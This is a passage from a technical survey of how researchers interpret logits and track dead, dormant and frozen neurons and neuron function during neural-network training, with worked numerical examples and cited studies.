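Logits can also become too large during language model training, according to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026). One remedy it describes is to subtract the average output weights after every training step. This keeps the average logit at exactly zero, so the trained model's logits are already centered.

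A common alternative, z-loss, penalizes the logarithm of the softmax denominator for moving away from zero. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that this doesn't force the logits toward zero, since some can become very negative without a penalty. If the penalty were exactly zero on every input, each logit would equal the logarithm of its probability, and the logits couldn't all shift by the same amount. In practice, z-loss only discourages such shifts.

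The risk in an ordinary model therefore depends on how its developers trained it. Analysts can measure this risk directly by computing the gradient of the average logit, which shows how much a pixel or neuron shifts all the class logits together.

Logit heatmaps usually look sensible even though the loss doesn't require it, which is still puzzling. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a classifier's logits also act as a rough model of what images in each class look like. On this view, the gradient of the "dog" logit shows how to make an image more typical of dogs. They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, by adding a training term that made the logits a better model of the images. The gradients became more structured and explained the predictions better, while making the logits a worse model of the images had the opposite effect. The added term lowered accuracy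 from 78.0% to 72.2% in their main comparison, so better classification doesn't explain the improvement in the gradients.

If this is right, a logit heatmap can look convincing because it shows what a class looks like, without showing why the network chose that class over another. The idea that ordinary training produces sensible heatmaps for the same reason is still a conjecture.

### Which score gives better heatmaps?

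Cai gives an example in which the two scores lead to different explanations. The image contains a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The logit heatmap for "tiger cat" also highlights the boxer, while the probability heatmap does not. For Grad-CAM, before it discards negative values, Cai proves that

probability heatmap for c = p_c × Σ p_k × (logit heatmap for c − logit heatmap for k)

where the sum covers the other classes. Suppose the logit heatmap for "tiger cat" has values of 3 on the cat and 2 on the dog, perhaps because both have fur, and the heatmap for "boxer" has values of 0 and 4. The difference is 3 on the cat and −2 on the dog, so the dog disappears when Grad-CAM drops the negative part. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025) supports the use of probabilities for such contrasts. It reimplemented an earlier method that explains why a network chose one class over others,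 and got good results with vision transformers too.

Cai proposes adding the logit to the logarithm of the probability, so that a heatmap keeps the contrast between classes but doesn't vanish when the network is very confident. However, adding g to every logit also adds g to this combined score, even though the probabilities stay the same. The log-odds would avoid both this problem and the vanishing heatmap.

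Comparisons across many images have led to conflicting advice. Lerma and Lucas generally favor probabilities, but suggest logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM. They recommend probabilities for integration methods, which add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Saturation at the end of the path affects these methods less because they also include gradients from earlier in the path, before the probability saturates.

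Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained image classifiers with a backdoor, so that a trigger pattern in an image made the network predict a chosen class. A good heatmap for that class should highlight the trigger. They replaced each heatmap's highest-ranked pixels with those from the clean image and checked whether the trigger still worked. They also measured how much of the trigger each heatmap highlighted.

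| Type of method | Lerma and Lucas: advice | Yang and colleagues: better score in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and similar | Logits for Grad-CAM | Probabilities |
| Single gradient at the input | Logits if gradients vanish | Varied, but logits located the trigger better |
| Integration along a path | Probabilities | Logits |

These results don't seem to depend on how the heatmaps were scored, since the preferences stayed the same whether Yang and colleagues measured changes in logits or in probabilities. They also tested a contrastive output, which worked about as well as the better of logits and probabilities for integration methods, but not for most other methods.

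The gap between logits and probabilities narrowed as the number of classes increased. Yang and colleagues attribute this to softmax spreading probability over more classes. But a network with 1,000 classes can still put nearly all the probability on one class, and the three datasets also differed in their images. Training networks on different numbers of classes from the same dataset would test the explanation better.

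A more recent comparison supports explaining probabilities rather than logits for at least one integration method. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, tested both on three image datasets with three classifiers each. Switching from probabilities to logits made the heatmaps worse in all nine cases. Their quality score, based on inserting and deleting important pixels, fell by an average of 0.129 from 0.405.

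Kim and colleagues say this is consistent with reports that saturated logits have very small or unstable gradients. That explanation is odd, because the saturation comes from softmax. The path may matter more. Suppose the gap between two logits grows steadily from 0 to 10 along the path. The probability then rises from 0.5 to 0.99995, with 98.7% of the rise in the first half, so an explanation of the probability depends almost entirely on the early images. Kim and colleagues' method introduces broad structure first and fine detail later, so its early images may already contain a recognizable object. On the standard method's straight path, the early images are faint copies of the whole picture. This difference could explain why probabilities suited their method, but checking it would require an experiment that varies both the path and the score.

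### Creating an image of a class

Logits have been the usual choice for creating an image that represents a class. Simonyan and colleagues used feature visualization to raise a class's logit, starting from a blank image and penalizing large pixel values. They avoided probabilities because the search could raise the probability of "dog" by lowering the logits of other classes, without making the image look more like a dog. Similarly, changing the toy network's input from x to x′ = (1, 1.1) raises the probability of A mainly by lowering logit B.

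Simonyan and colleagues also tried optimizing probabilities, and the resulting images were less clear. They took this as support for their explanation, that the search can raise a class's probability by suppressing the other classes. *Feature Visualization* suggests that softmax may instead make the search harder. When a network is undecided among 1,000 classes, the factor p(1 − p) in the gradient is only about 0.001. *Feature Visualization* reports that an equivalent objective, usually easier to optimize, seemed no better than raw probabilities. This informal result is some evidence against the second explanation. The article also reports that probabilities work well if a generative model keeps the search close to realistic images, which leaves fewer unnatural ways to suppress the other classes.

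An image optimized for a logit may contain features that raise many logits at once. In the network with 10x₁ added, optimizing an image for either class A or class B would mostly increase x₁. Srinivas and Fleuret think such images may be of limited use for understanding how a classifier tells classes apart. The images are better suited to showing what the network associates with a class.

### The middle of an output neuron's range

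An output neuron is labeled with the class that training rewarded it for detecting, but it may also respond to something that often appears alongside that class. This can be hard to see in the images with the highest logits, because they often contain plenty of real evidence for the class too.

O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, used simple pictures of squares, ovals and hearts to show that images with logits near zero can reveal a shortcut that the highest-logit images don't. In one version of the training data, a shape's position predicted its class about 60% of the time, and squares tended to appear on the left. The six images with the highest "square" logits were all large squares, and their positions gave no sign of the shortcut. Of six images with logits near zero, three were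 other shapes on the left, and the rest included squares that weren't on the left. The neuron had evidently learned to treat position as partial evidence for a square.

O'Mahony and colleagues used this to develop a method for repairing classifiers. They collect the images whose logit for a class is close to zero, use a vision-language model to remove those that seem mislabeled, and group the rest by their activations in the layer before the output. A person looks at a few images from each group to see what they have in common. The researchers then retrain only the last layer on a balanced selection.

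In one test, the network had to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Only 1% of the training images showed blond men. Among the images near zero, one group had hair between brown and blond, and another had problems such as poor lighting. A third group showed blond people with features that people tend to associate with men, such as short hair, which exposed the network's reliance on gender. The other test, Waterbirds, has a similar shortcut, because most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land.

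| Dataset | Accuracy on the worst group, before | After | Average accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.4% | 87.8% | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 85.5% | 95.4% | 90.9% |

The method greatly improved results for the worst group but lowered average accuracy somewhat, especially on CelebA. The gains can't be credited to the middle range alone, because the method also includes grouping, human judgment and retraining. An earlier method, GEORGE, grouped all the images instead of only those near zero and reached 76.2% and 53.7% on the worst groups. This suggests that selecting the middle range helps, although the two methods also differ in how they retrain the network.

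A logit of zero has no fixed meaning. Adding the same function of the input to every logit would change which images are near zero without changing any prediction. With two classes, it would be safer to select images where the difference between the logits is near zero, because the network always gives both classes nearly equal probability on those images. O'Mahony and colleagues leave the middle range of hidden neurons to future work. Hidden neurons have no labels, so an analyst would need to work out a neuron's main concept before looking for shortcuts associated with it.

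## Dead, switching and frozen neurons during training

Analysts who study a finished network can find faults only after the expensive training is over, so engineers track simpler statistics during training, such as the share of neurons that never fire. These can show whether the network is still able to learn, but not what any neuron represents.

### Signal size at initialization

Training starts from random weights. Suppose each neuron in a layer has n inputs, no bias, and independent random weights with an average of 0 and a variance of v. Averaged over the random weights, the square of its pre-activation is

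mean of z² = n × v × mean of a²

where a stands for the activations of the previous layer. Products of two different weights average out to zero, which leaves only the squares.

If positive and negative weights are equally likely, the previous layer's pre-activations are symmetric around zero, so ReLU removes half of their mean square. Each layer therefore multiplies the mean square of the pre-activations by n × v / 2, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron and v is the variance of the weights. A variance of 2/n makes this factor exactly 1. For neurons with 512 inputs, the weights then have a standard deviation of √(2/512) = 0.0625. Kaiming He and colleagues published this rule, known as He initialization, in 2015.

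With a variance of 1/n instead, the mean square halves at every layer. After 20 layers it is about a millionth of its original value, so typical pre-activations are a thousandth of their original size. Counting active neurons wouldn't reveal this shrinkage, because without biases, multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change the sign of any pre-activation, and about half the neurons are on under either variance. Once training adds biases, a bias of −0.01 outweighs pre-activations of around 0.001 and switches the neuron off on every input. An engineer can catch the shrinkage before training by plotting the mean square at each layer.

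ReLU can cause another problem even when the mean square is steady. Its activations are never negative, so their averages over the data are positive. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies those averages by its own weights, which shifts its pre-activation by the same amount on every input. The figures below are for wide layers with He initialization and unrelated inputs.

| Layer | Share of the mean square that is the same on every input | Share that varies between inputs |
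|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 32% | 68% |
| 3 | 49% | 51% |
| 4 | 60% | 40% |

The total is the same in every layer, but by the fourth layer most of it comes from an offset that carries no information about the input. If pre-activations follow a bell curve, about 0.6% of the neurons in that layer fire on fewer than one input in a thousand before training begins. Engineers should therefore also measure how much each neuron's pre-activation varies between inputs. According to *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), neurons that start dead recover only slowly when this kind of offset is large.

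Batch normalization removes the offset by subtracting each neuron's average over a batch of examples. In *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), a study of networks that have to keep learning new tasks, a version of batch normalization kept firing rates near 50%, while layer normalization left them more spread out across layers. This makes sense because layer normalization rescales all the neurons together on one input, so a neuron can keep its own offset.

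### How neurons die and revive

ReLU blocks the gradient to a silent neuron's input weights w, as the middle factor in this formula shows:

gradient for w = average over examples of (gradient for a) × (1 if z > 0, otherwise 0) × (the neuron's inputs)

If a neuron is off on every example, the prediction error can't change its weights or bias. The gradients for its input weights and bias are zero, and so is the gradient for its output vector, because that gradient is proportional to the activation.

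The neuron's inputs can still change if they come from earlier layers that are learning. For example, a neuron with weights (1, −1) and a bias of −0.5 has a pre-activation of −0.7 on an example where the previous layer outputs (0.4, 0.6). If training changes those inputs to (1.2, 0.3), the pre-activation becomes 0.4 and the neuron fires again with the same weights.

A first-layer neuron can't revive this way, because its inputs are the data. It needs new data or something that changes its weights directly. Weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at each step, doesn't help if it shrinks the weights and bias by the same factor, since the sign of z stays the same. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) uses a penalty that keeps a layer's weight vectors nearly at right angles to one another. As the active neurons learn, the penalty also rotates the dead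 neurons' weight vectors, which can revive some of them but isn't guaranteed to.

Reports differ on how often neurons revive. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) concludes from a two-neuron example that ReLU neurons rarely stay dead throughout training. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) found that in ResNet-18, an image network, over 99% of the neurons that died under Adam never revived. With stochastic gradient descent plus momentum, about 75% of the neurons that died were still dead at the end of training. Both accounts can be right, because a neuron can fire for much of training and then die permanently.

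### Choosing a window

No one can check a language model's neurons on every possible text, so the number of neurons counted as dead depends on how much text the analyst uses. Suppose a neuron fires at random, on average once per 10 million tokens. The chance that it never fires in a sample of T tokens, and so is counted as dead, is e^(−T / 10 million).

| Tokens checked | Chance that this neuron looks dead |
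|---|---|
| 1 million | 90% |
| 10 million | 37% |
| 50 million | 0.7% |

Real text makes the problem worse because rare subjects come in clusters. If the neuron fired in bursts of five at the same average rate, it would look dead in 98% of 1-million-token samples.

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts dead features over windows of 10 to 50 million tokens, and warns that counts from a single batch often mark rarely firing features as dead. It also reports a recovery rate, the share of features silent in one window that fire in the next. This rate can also be misleading, because with windows of 10 million tokens, the neuron above would have a 63% chance of "recovering" after a silent window without having changed.

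The most detailed recent figures on language models come from *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, in which Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models with gated ReLU neurons and an added penalty on the size of the activations. They counted a neuron as dead for a training step if it never fired on any of that step's tokens, just over 1 million, so their dead counts depend on that window. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, sparsity settled after about 1,000 steps, or 1 billion tokens. At the recommended penalty, an average of 29 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer were active on each token, compared with 911 without the penalty. More than 30% of neurons were dead, and stronger penalties raised that share.

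The penalty makes deaths hard to reverse. It pushes active neurons toward zero, but a neuron that is off on every input gets no gradient from the penalty or the prediction error. Cetin and colleagues therefore tried adding a little random noise to the gate weights of silent neurons after every step, while shrinking the existing weights by 10%. This nearly eliminated dead neurons.

Yet the model's loss barely changed (2.298 with the resets, 2.297 without), and average accuracy on seven tasks rose only from 46.2% to 46.6%. Having a third of its neurons dead evidently did little harm at this scale. The resets may also do harm that these averages don't show. A neuron that fires only once per 10 million tokens would go through about ten resets between firings, which would shrink its original gate weights to 35% of their size. A model trained this way might have trouble keeping neurons for very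 rare things.

### Dormant neurons and lost plasticity

Counting exact zeros is of little use for smooth activation functions, so researchers often count *dormant* neurons instead. A neuron is dormant if its average activation size, divided by the average for its layer, is below a small threshold such as 0.01. Sokar and colleagues introduced this measure in 2023 and found that dormant neurons build up in game-playing agents, and that resetting these neurons helped the agents keep learning.

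Because the score is relative, a neuron can become dormant even if its own activation doesn't fall. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that more than 95% of the neurons in the eighth layer of a 53-million-parameter model were dormant. The other 5% must then have averaged about 20 times the layer's mean activation. The count alone doesn't show whether activations fell in most of the layer or grew very large in a few neurons.

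*Plasticity* is a network's ability to keep learning when its data or task changes, and the share of dormant neurons is an unreliable measure of it. The smallest model in the same study, with 12 million parameters, lost the most plasticity. It kept losing plasticity after the fifth training cycle, even though its share of dormant neurons had stopped rising. In one experiment in *Load Balancing Neurons*, a network trained with a method that resets dormant neurons ended with 62.3% of its neurons dormant, compared with 50.0% for a network trained without resets.

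Measuring dormancy also misses ReLU neurons that are always on. These neurons add no nonlinearity, but their activations are usually too large for them to count as dormant. A histogram of firing rates shows both kinds of frozen neuron, with dead neurons near 0% and always-on neurons near 100%.

### Neurons that receive almost no updates

A more direct approach is to measure how much a neuron is learning. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) defines a dead neuron as one that persistently receives both small gradients and small weight updates. This definition also works for SwiGLU neurons.

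Their study concerns Muon, a training algorithm that developers now use for many large language models. Muon keeps a running average of recent gradients for each weight matrix, then adjusts that matrix so that it stretches vectors equally in every direction. If a layer has no more neurons than inputs, every neuron gets an update of the same length. In most MLP layers, however, there are several times more neurons than inputs, and the lengths can differ greatly. Dewulf and colleagues prove that

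length of a neuron's update ≤ length of its averaged gradient / smallest stretch of the gradient matrix

before multiplying by the learning rate. For example, a neuron with a gradient of length 0.01 in a matrix whose smallest stretch is 0.5 gets an update no longer than 0.02. With four times as many neurons as inputs, a typical update has length 0.5. A neuron that starts with weak gradients therefore learns slowly, which can keep its gradients weak.

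Dewulf and colleagues also looked for dead neurons in finished models trained with Muon. They ran the models on text without changing the weights and counted a neuron as dead if the updates it would have received were tiny and its activations were far below the layer's median. In Rnj-1, an open model with 8.3 billion parameters, about 5,630 of 524,288 neurons (1.1%) met both conditions, nearly all of them in the first ten layers. Neurons that were dead on one dataset were almost always dead on the other three, which included code and mathematics, so they probably weren't inactive just because the text lacked the subject they respond to.

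In Laguna-XS.2, a mixture-of-experts model, 28.6% of the neurons in the first layer were dead. That is the model's only ordinary MLP layer, so the result can't show whether dead neurons are also concentrated in the early layers of mixture-of-experts models. The test on finished models is weaker than the definition used during training, because a neuron that has finished learning also gets small gradients. Some neurons in Rnj-1's later layers would have received tiny updates but had large activations, so it would have been wrong to count them as dead. Dewulf and colleagues call these results preliminary.

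Their own algorithm, Aurora, gives all the neurons in a layer updates of nearly equal length. A model with 1.1 billion parameters averaged 57.2% on eight benchmarks with Aurora and 56.0% with Muon. But the model averaged only 55.5% with a simpler fix that also eliminated the dead neurons, so preventing deaths probably doesn't explain all of Aurora's advantage.

### Lazy training

Neurons can all be alive while the network has stopped changing what they detect. One way to check is to record the sign of every pre-activation at two points in training, using the same inputs:

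sign stability = number of neuron-input pairs with the same sign both times / total number of pairs

Suppose the three-neuron network's pre-activations on x change from (−1, 1.5, 0.5) to (−1.2, 1.4, −0.1), and those on x′ change from (−0.1, 1.05, −0.4) to (0.2, 1.1, −0.5). Four of the six signs stay the same, so the stability is 67%.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, studied a regime in which a network fits its training data while its weights barely move. They called this *lazy training*. The network then behaves almost like its linear approximation around the initial weights:

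output ≈ initial output + (initial gradient) · (change in weights)

A network in which few neurons switch on or off during training learns by recombining the features it started with instead of developing new ones. Multiplying the network's output by a large number can cause this. With a factor of 1,000, the weights need to move only about a thousandth as far to produce the same change in the output, so few pre-activations cross zero.

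In experiments added in 2019, Chizat and colleagues used sign stability to check that they had made image networks lazy. They trained widened networks both normally and with the output multiplied by 10 million, and stability in the second, lazy version was 100%.

| Network | Test accuracy, ordinary | Test accuracy, lazy | Training accuracy, lazy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 89.7% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
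| ResNet-18 | 91.0% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

Learning new features clearly helped, but the gap is partly due to the lazy networks' failure to fit their training images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this failure to a linear approximation that gradient descent is slow to optimize. Other methods that don't learn features reached 82% to 84% on the same test.

High stability isn't proof of lazy training. The weights of a neuron that is always on can change a great deal without any of its pre-activations changing sign. Sparse networks also have high stability by default. If a share p of pairs are on at each of two checkpoints and the two patterns are unrelated, the expected stability is p² + (1 − p)². This is 50% when half the pairs are on, but about 99% at the sparsity of the penalized model that Cetin and colleagues trained. In such a network, it's better to measure what share of the pairs that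 were on at the first checkpoint are still on at the second.

### When activation patterns settle

Comparing only the start and end of training can't show when the signs changed. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, therefore tracked changes in activation patterns over shorter intervals. They used these changes to study *grokking*, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones.

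Their small transformer learned to add numbers modulo 117 from a fifth of all possible pairs. It usually got the training pairs right within 1,000 steps. In one set of runs, they kept the learning rate too low for grokking and then raised it. Raising it to 0.01 changed the activation patterns and led to grokking, even after several hundred thousand steps. Raising it to 0.001 did neither.

The size of the weight updates can't replace this measurement. Lyle and colleagues trained image networks on part of a dataset and then on all of it. In the second phase, a network whose weights had grown freely and one whose weights they had kept at a fixed size received about equally large updates, but the first network's activation patterns changed less and it did worse on new images. An update of length 1 turns a weight vector of length 10 much less than it turns a vector of length 2. Changing patterns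 don't guarantee improvement, though, since a network can move from one poor set of features to another.

Newer measurements suggest that sign patterns often settle before weights do. In *Regime Change Hypothesis*, Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) compared the share of signs that flipped from one batch to the next with the average change in the weights. They rescaled both curves to run from about 0 to 1, then divided the average height of the weight curve by that of the pattern curve. The ratio was above 1 in 17 of 18 runs, which means that pattern changes fell off sooner, relative to their own peak. It was 12 for GPT-2 and 11 for an image transformer, but 1.05 to 1.23 for three simple networks and 0.71 for a fourth.

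These ratios don't mean that patterns settled 12 times faster. GPT-2's weight curve had an average height of 0.97, so its weight updates hardly shrank during training. The researchers kept the learning rate constant, and Adam-family algorithms tend to make updates of similar size even when gradients are small, so part of the high ratio may reflect the training algorithm. Even if only 0.1% of signs flip in each batch, the pattern could be very different after 1,000 batches, or nearly the same if the same few neurons keep switching back and forth.

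### Why logits keep growing

A classifier's logits usually keep growing after it gets every training example right. The reason is the loss. With two classes, the loss on an example is

loss = log(1 + e^(−margin))

where the *margin* is the correct class's logit minus the other one. The example counts as correct once the margin is above 0, but the loss never reaches 0. It is 0.127 at a margin of 2 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10. If every example is correct, doubling all the logits always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing them up unless something like weight decay holds them back. The growth slows down, however. With fixed features and plain gradient descent, each further increase of 1 in a large margin takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before.

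Large logits therefore show that a network is confident, but not that it is accurate. Suppose a network is right on 95% of new examples with a margin of 2 and wrong on the rest with a margin of −2. If training multiplies all its logits by five, accuracy stays at 95% but the average loss on new examples rises from 0.23 to 0.50, because the network becomes much more confident in its wrong answers.

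Logits can also grow without any change in what the hidden neurons detect. In a three-layer ReLU network without biases, making every weight 10% larger makes the logits 33% larger and leaves every activation pattern the same. An analyst can remove this effect by dividing the margin by the product of the layers' weight sizes. If this normalized margin is still rising, the network is separating the classes better. If only the raw margin is rising, the weights are just getting larger, and updates of a given size will change their direction less.

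The smallest margins are the most informative about what training is still changing. An example's gradient shrinks as the probability of the correct class nears 1, so the gradient with respect to the logits is about 2,600 times as large at a margin of 2 as at a margin of 10. Late in training, a few difficult or mislabeled examples can account for most of the remaining gradient.

### Which measurement gives the earliest warning

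A dead count is a late warning. Suppose a neuron's pre-activations follow a bell curve whose average drifts downward during training:

| Average pre-activation, in standard deviations | Expected firings per million tokens |
|---|---|
| −1 | 159,000 |
| −2 | 23,000 |
| −3 | 1,350 |
| −4 | 32 |
| −5 | 0.3 |

As the ratio of the neuron's average pre-activation to its spread falls from −1 to −4, the neuron loses 99.98% of its firings and nearly all of its chances to learn, but it still fires often enough to be counted as alive over a million tokens. Tracking the ratio would have shown the drift much earlier, while the neuron still received enough gradient to recover.

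Other failures show up first elsewhere:

| Failure | Early sign | Measurement that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Signals shrink or grow with depth | Mean square of pre-activations in each layer, before training | Share of neurons that are on |
| ReLU neurons drift toward silence | Average pre-activation divided by its spread | Dead count |
| Gated neurons stop learning | Each neuron's update size compared with the rest of its layer | Count of exact zeros |
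| Features stop changing | Sign changes over a long interval | Training loss or raw update size |
| Mistakes become overconfident | Margins on new examples | Accuracy |

Loss of plasticity has no equally dependable early sign, probably because it has several causes. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* also tracked attention heads that had become inactive, which it calls lazy heads. In one model, the number of lazy heads rose before plasticity began to fall, but in the 12-million-parameter model it rose only afterward.

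## When neurons acquire their functions during training

Counts of dead neurons and sign changes can't show when a neuron acquired its function. To find that out, an analyst has to measure the neuron at several checkpoints, which requires a way to recognize it each time.

### Following one neuron

A neuron is easy to track within one training run. Training adjusts the weights in place, so neuron 345 in layer 6 keeps its index from the first step to the last. The index only identifies a position, though, and an algorithm that resets idle neurons can put a new neuron there.

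A neuron's index can't be used to find its counterpart in another training run. If someone swaps neurons 1 and 3 in the three-neuron network, along with their input weights, biases and output vectors, the network adds the same contributions in a different order and gives the same logits. Three neurons have six orderings, and a layer with thousands of neurons has far too many to check. Analysts therefore have to match neurons by their behavior, usually by correlating their activations on the same inputs.

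Within a run, the simplest measure is how far a neuron's input weights have turned between two checkpoints:

cosine change = 1 − (w_early · w_late) / (‖w_early‖ × ‖w_late‖)

This measure is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. It ignores their length, which avoids the scaling problem, but it also ignores the bias.

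A neuron's activations can stay the same on some inputs while its weights change. Suppose training moves neuron 2's input weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.5, 0), a cosine change of 0.29. The activation does not change on any input where x₂ is twice x₁, such as (1, 2). An analyst whose data contained only such inputs would see no change, but on (2, 1) the activation doubles from 1.5 to 3. In deeper layers, a neuron's activations can also change while its weights stay the same, because earlier layers change its inputs.

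### Class-selective neurons in the first epoch

Image classifiers have neurons in their early layers that respond much more to one class than to the others, although the network doesn't need to choose a class until the end. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, investigated when these neurons appear and whether they are useful. They used a *class selectivity index*:

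selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the others. If a neuron averages 0.9 on dogs, 0.2 on cats and 0.1 on cars, μ_rest is 0.15 and the index is (0.9 − 0.15)/(0.9 + 0.15) = 0.71. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

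Ranadive and colleagues trained ten copies of the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the training data. After each epoch they computed the index on 50,000 validation images, treating each channel as one neuron. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. It then fell over three to five epochs and leveled off in the first three of the network's four groups of layers, but stayed high in the last group, which is closest to the class scores.

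Part of the early rise might have little to do with classes, because the index also rises when a neuron becomes sparser. Suppose a neuron fires at a fixed strength on a random 1% of images. With 50 validation images per class, it fires on an average of 0.5 images per class, but the class with the most among the 1,000 will typically have four. The index is then (0.08 − 0.01)/(0.08 + 0.01) = 0.78, even though the neuron carries no information about class. Real channels are less extreme, since their activations are averages over many positions in the image. Recomputing the index with shuffled class labels would show how much of the rise is unrelated to class.

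To test whether the network relied on selective neurons, Ranadive and colleagues zeroed channels at different points in training, either in order of selectivity or at random. In the early and middle layers, removing the selective channels did more damage in the first epochs than later, although the trend was weak in the second group of layers. Random removal did about the same damage throughout training, and more than selective removal at every epoch. The selective channels in these layers were therefore more important early in training than late, but never more important than a typical channel. Removing selective channels did more harm than random removal only in the last group of layers.

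Ablation measures what a network relies on at one checkpoint, which may differ from what it needed to reach that checkpoint. Ranadive and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a penalty equal to 20 times the average selectivity of the early and middle layers.

| When the penalty applied | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start of training onward | Clearly worse throughout |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | Little or none |
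| From the start, but only for the first few epochs | Slow recovery, taking more than 20 epochs |

A penalty on selectivity that began one epoch late did almost no harm, even though it stayed on for the rest of training. This is good evidence that something important happens in the first epoch. "Critical" may be too strong a word, since networks recovered once the penalty was removed. Strongly rewarding selectivity for the first four epochs also made the networks much worse.

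It is less clear whether the loss of selectivity itself caused the harm. A network can lower the index by adding a positive constant to a neuron's activations, which removes no information about class. Adding 1 to each average in the dog example cuts the index from 0.71 to 0.25 but leaves the gap between dogs and the rest at 0.75. The penalty may have harmed early training by encouraging offsets like this. A useful control would be an equally strong early penalty on a statistic unrelated to class.

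Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective neurons begin as crude shortcuts. Early in training, the activations of the first and last layers have very similar structure, which they take as a sign that the network is still nearly linear. Late layers could then pass along the class information extracted by the early layers. As the network becomes less linear, the early layers can specialize in other things, but some selective neurons remain. This explanation fits the timing of when selectivity appears, but they present it as speculation.

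### Neurons that reappear in other runs

If training gives a neuron a particular function because that function is useful, other training runs should produce a similar neuron. Gurnee and colleagues called such neurons *universal* in their 2024 work on GPT-2. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), Nandan, Chou and colleagues looked for them at three points in the training of five GPT-2 Small models with different random initial weights.

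They ran the models on 5 million tokens and correlated the activations of neurons in one model with those in each of the others. Correlation ignores scale, so a neuron still matches if another run has learned it with activations ten times as large. (For gated neurons, one would also have to accept strong negative correlations because of their sign symmetry.)

With tens of thousands of candidates, almost any neuron will have a fairly good match somewhere. Nandan and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline:

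excess correlation = best match among the other model's neurons − best match after randomly rotating that model's layers

The rotation keeps the information in each layer but mixes the individual neurons together. A neuron whose best match is 0.8 before the rotation and 0.2 after it has an excess of 0.6. A neuron counted as universal if its excess was above 0.5, and the analysis was repeated with two other thresholds.

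| Training step | Neurons with excess above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The trend is the same at every threshold, but the share of neurons that count as universal depends heavily on which threshold is used. At the 0.5 threshold, 83% of the final share was already present at the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training, so the data can't show when most of these neurons appeared. The Wasserstein neurons in Pythia were distinct within 25,000 steps, which suggests that earlier checkpoints would be worth checking.

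More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. The total rose slowly, but more neurons gained or lost the label than the net change shows. If 85% persisted from step 100,000 to step 200,000, then 0.71% of all neurons lost the label and 1.53% gained it, for a net rise of 0.82 percentage points. A neuron can also lose the label without changing, because its match in the other model changed or because its excess fell from 0.51 to 0.49.

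Nandan and colleagues report that zeroing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing the non-universal ones changed them very little. The second result is hard to accept as stated, because they describe zeroing all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 94% of the neurons in the model. If they zeroed fewer, the comparison depends heavily on how many. Universal neurons in the first layer also had a far larger effect than those in other layers, so the overall result may depend mostly on that layer.

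### Movement shared by all the neurons

Most GPT-2 neurons had no close counterpart in another training run. The runs may still have learned the same things, since two layers can hold the same information and divide it among their neurons differently. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, found that as image networks get wider, the activations of separately trained copies come closer to being rotations of each other. In their account, a layer's neurons are random draws from a distribution that training shapes, so which neurons a run gets is largely a matter of chance.

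They tested a strict version of this idea on networks with fixed image filters, in which training sets only the weights that combine the filters' outputs. Training mostly changed the covariance of the weights, meaning how widely the weight vectors spread in each direction and how their entries vary together. It left the initial random differences between neurons nearly unchanged. New neurons drawn at random with the same covariance gave similar accuracy if the network was wide enough. Much of the learning was therefore a collective change across the whole population, even though it looks like thousands of neurons learning separately.

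Cosine change can't distinguish the two. Suppose training stretches every neuron's input weights threefold along the first coordinate and does nothing else:

| Input weights before | Input weights after | Cosine change |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 0.11 |
| (−1, 2) | (−3, 2) | 0.13 |

An analyst might conclude that the first neuron learned nothing while the other two changed their function, although all three underwent the same transformation. To separate shared from individual change, the analyst can find the single matrix that best maps all the early weight vectors to the late ones, then examine what it leaves unexplained for each neuron. This requires many more neurons than inputs. Even with four times as many neurons as inputs, the matrix would absorb about a quarter of any purely random individual change.

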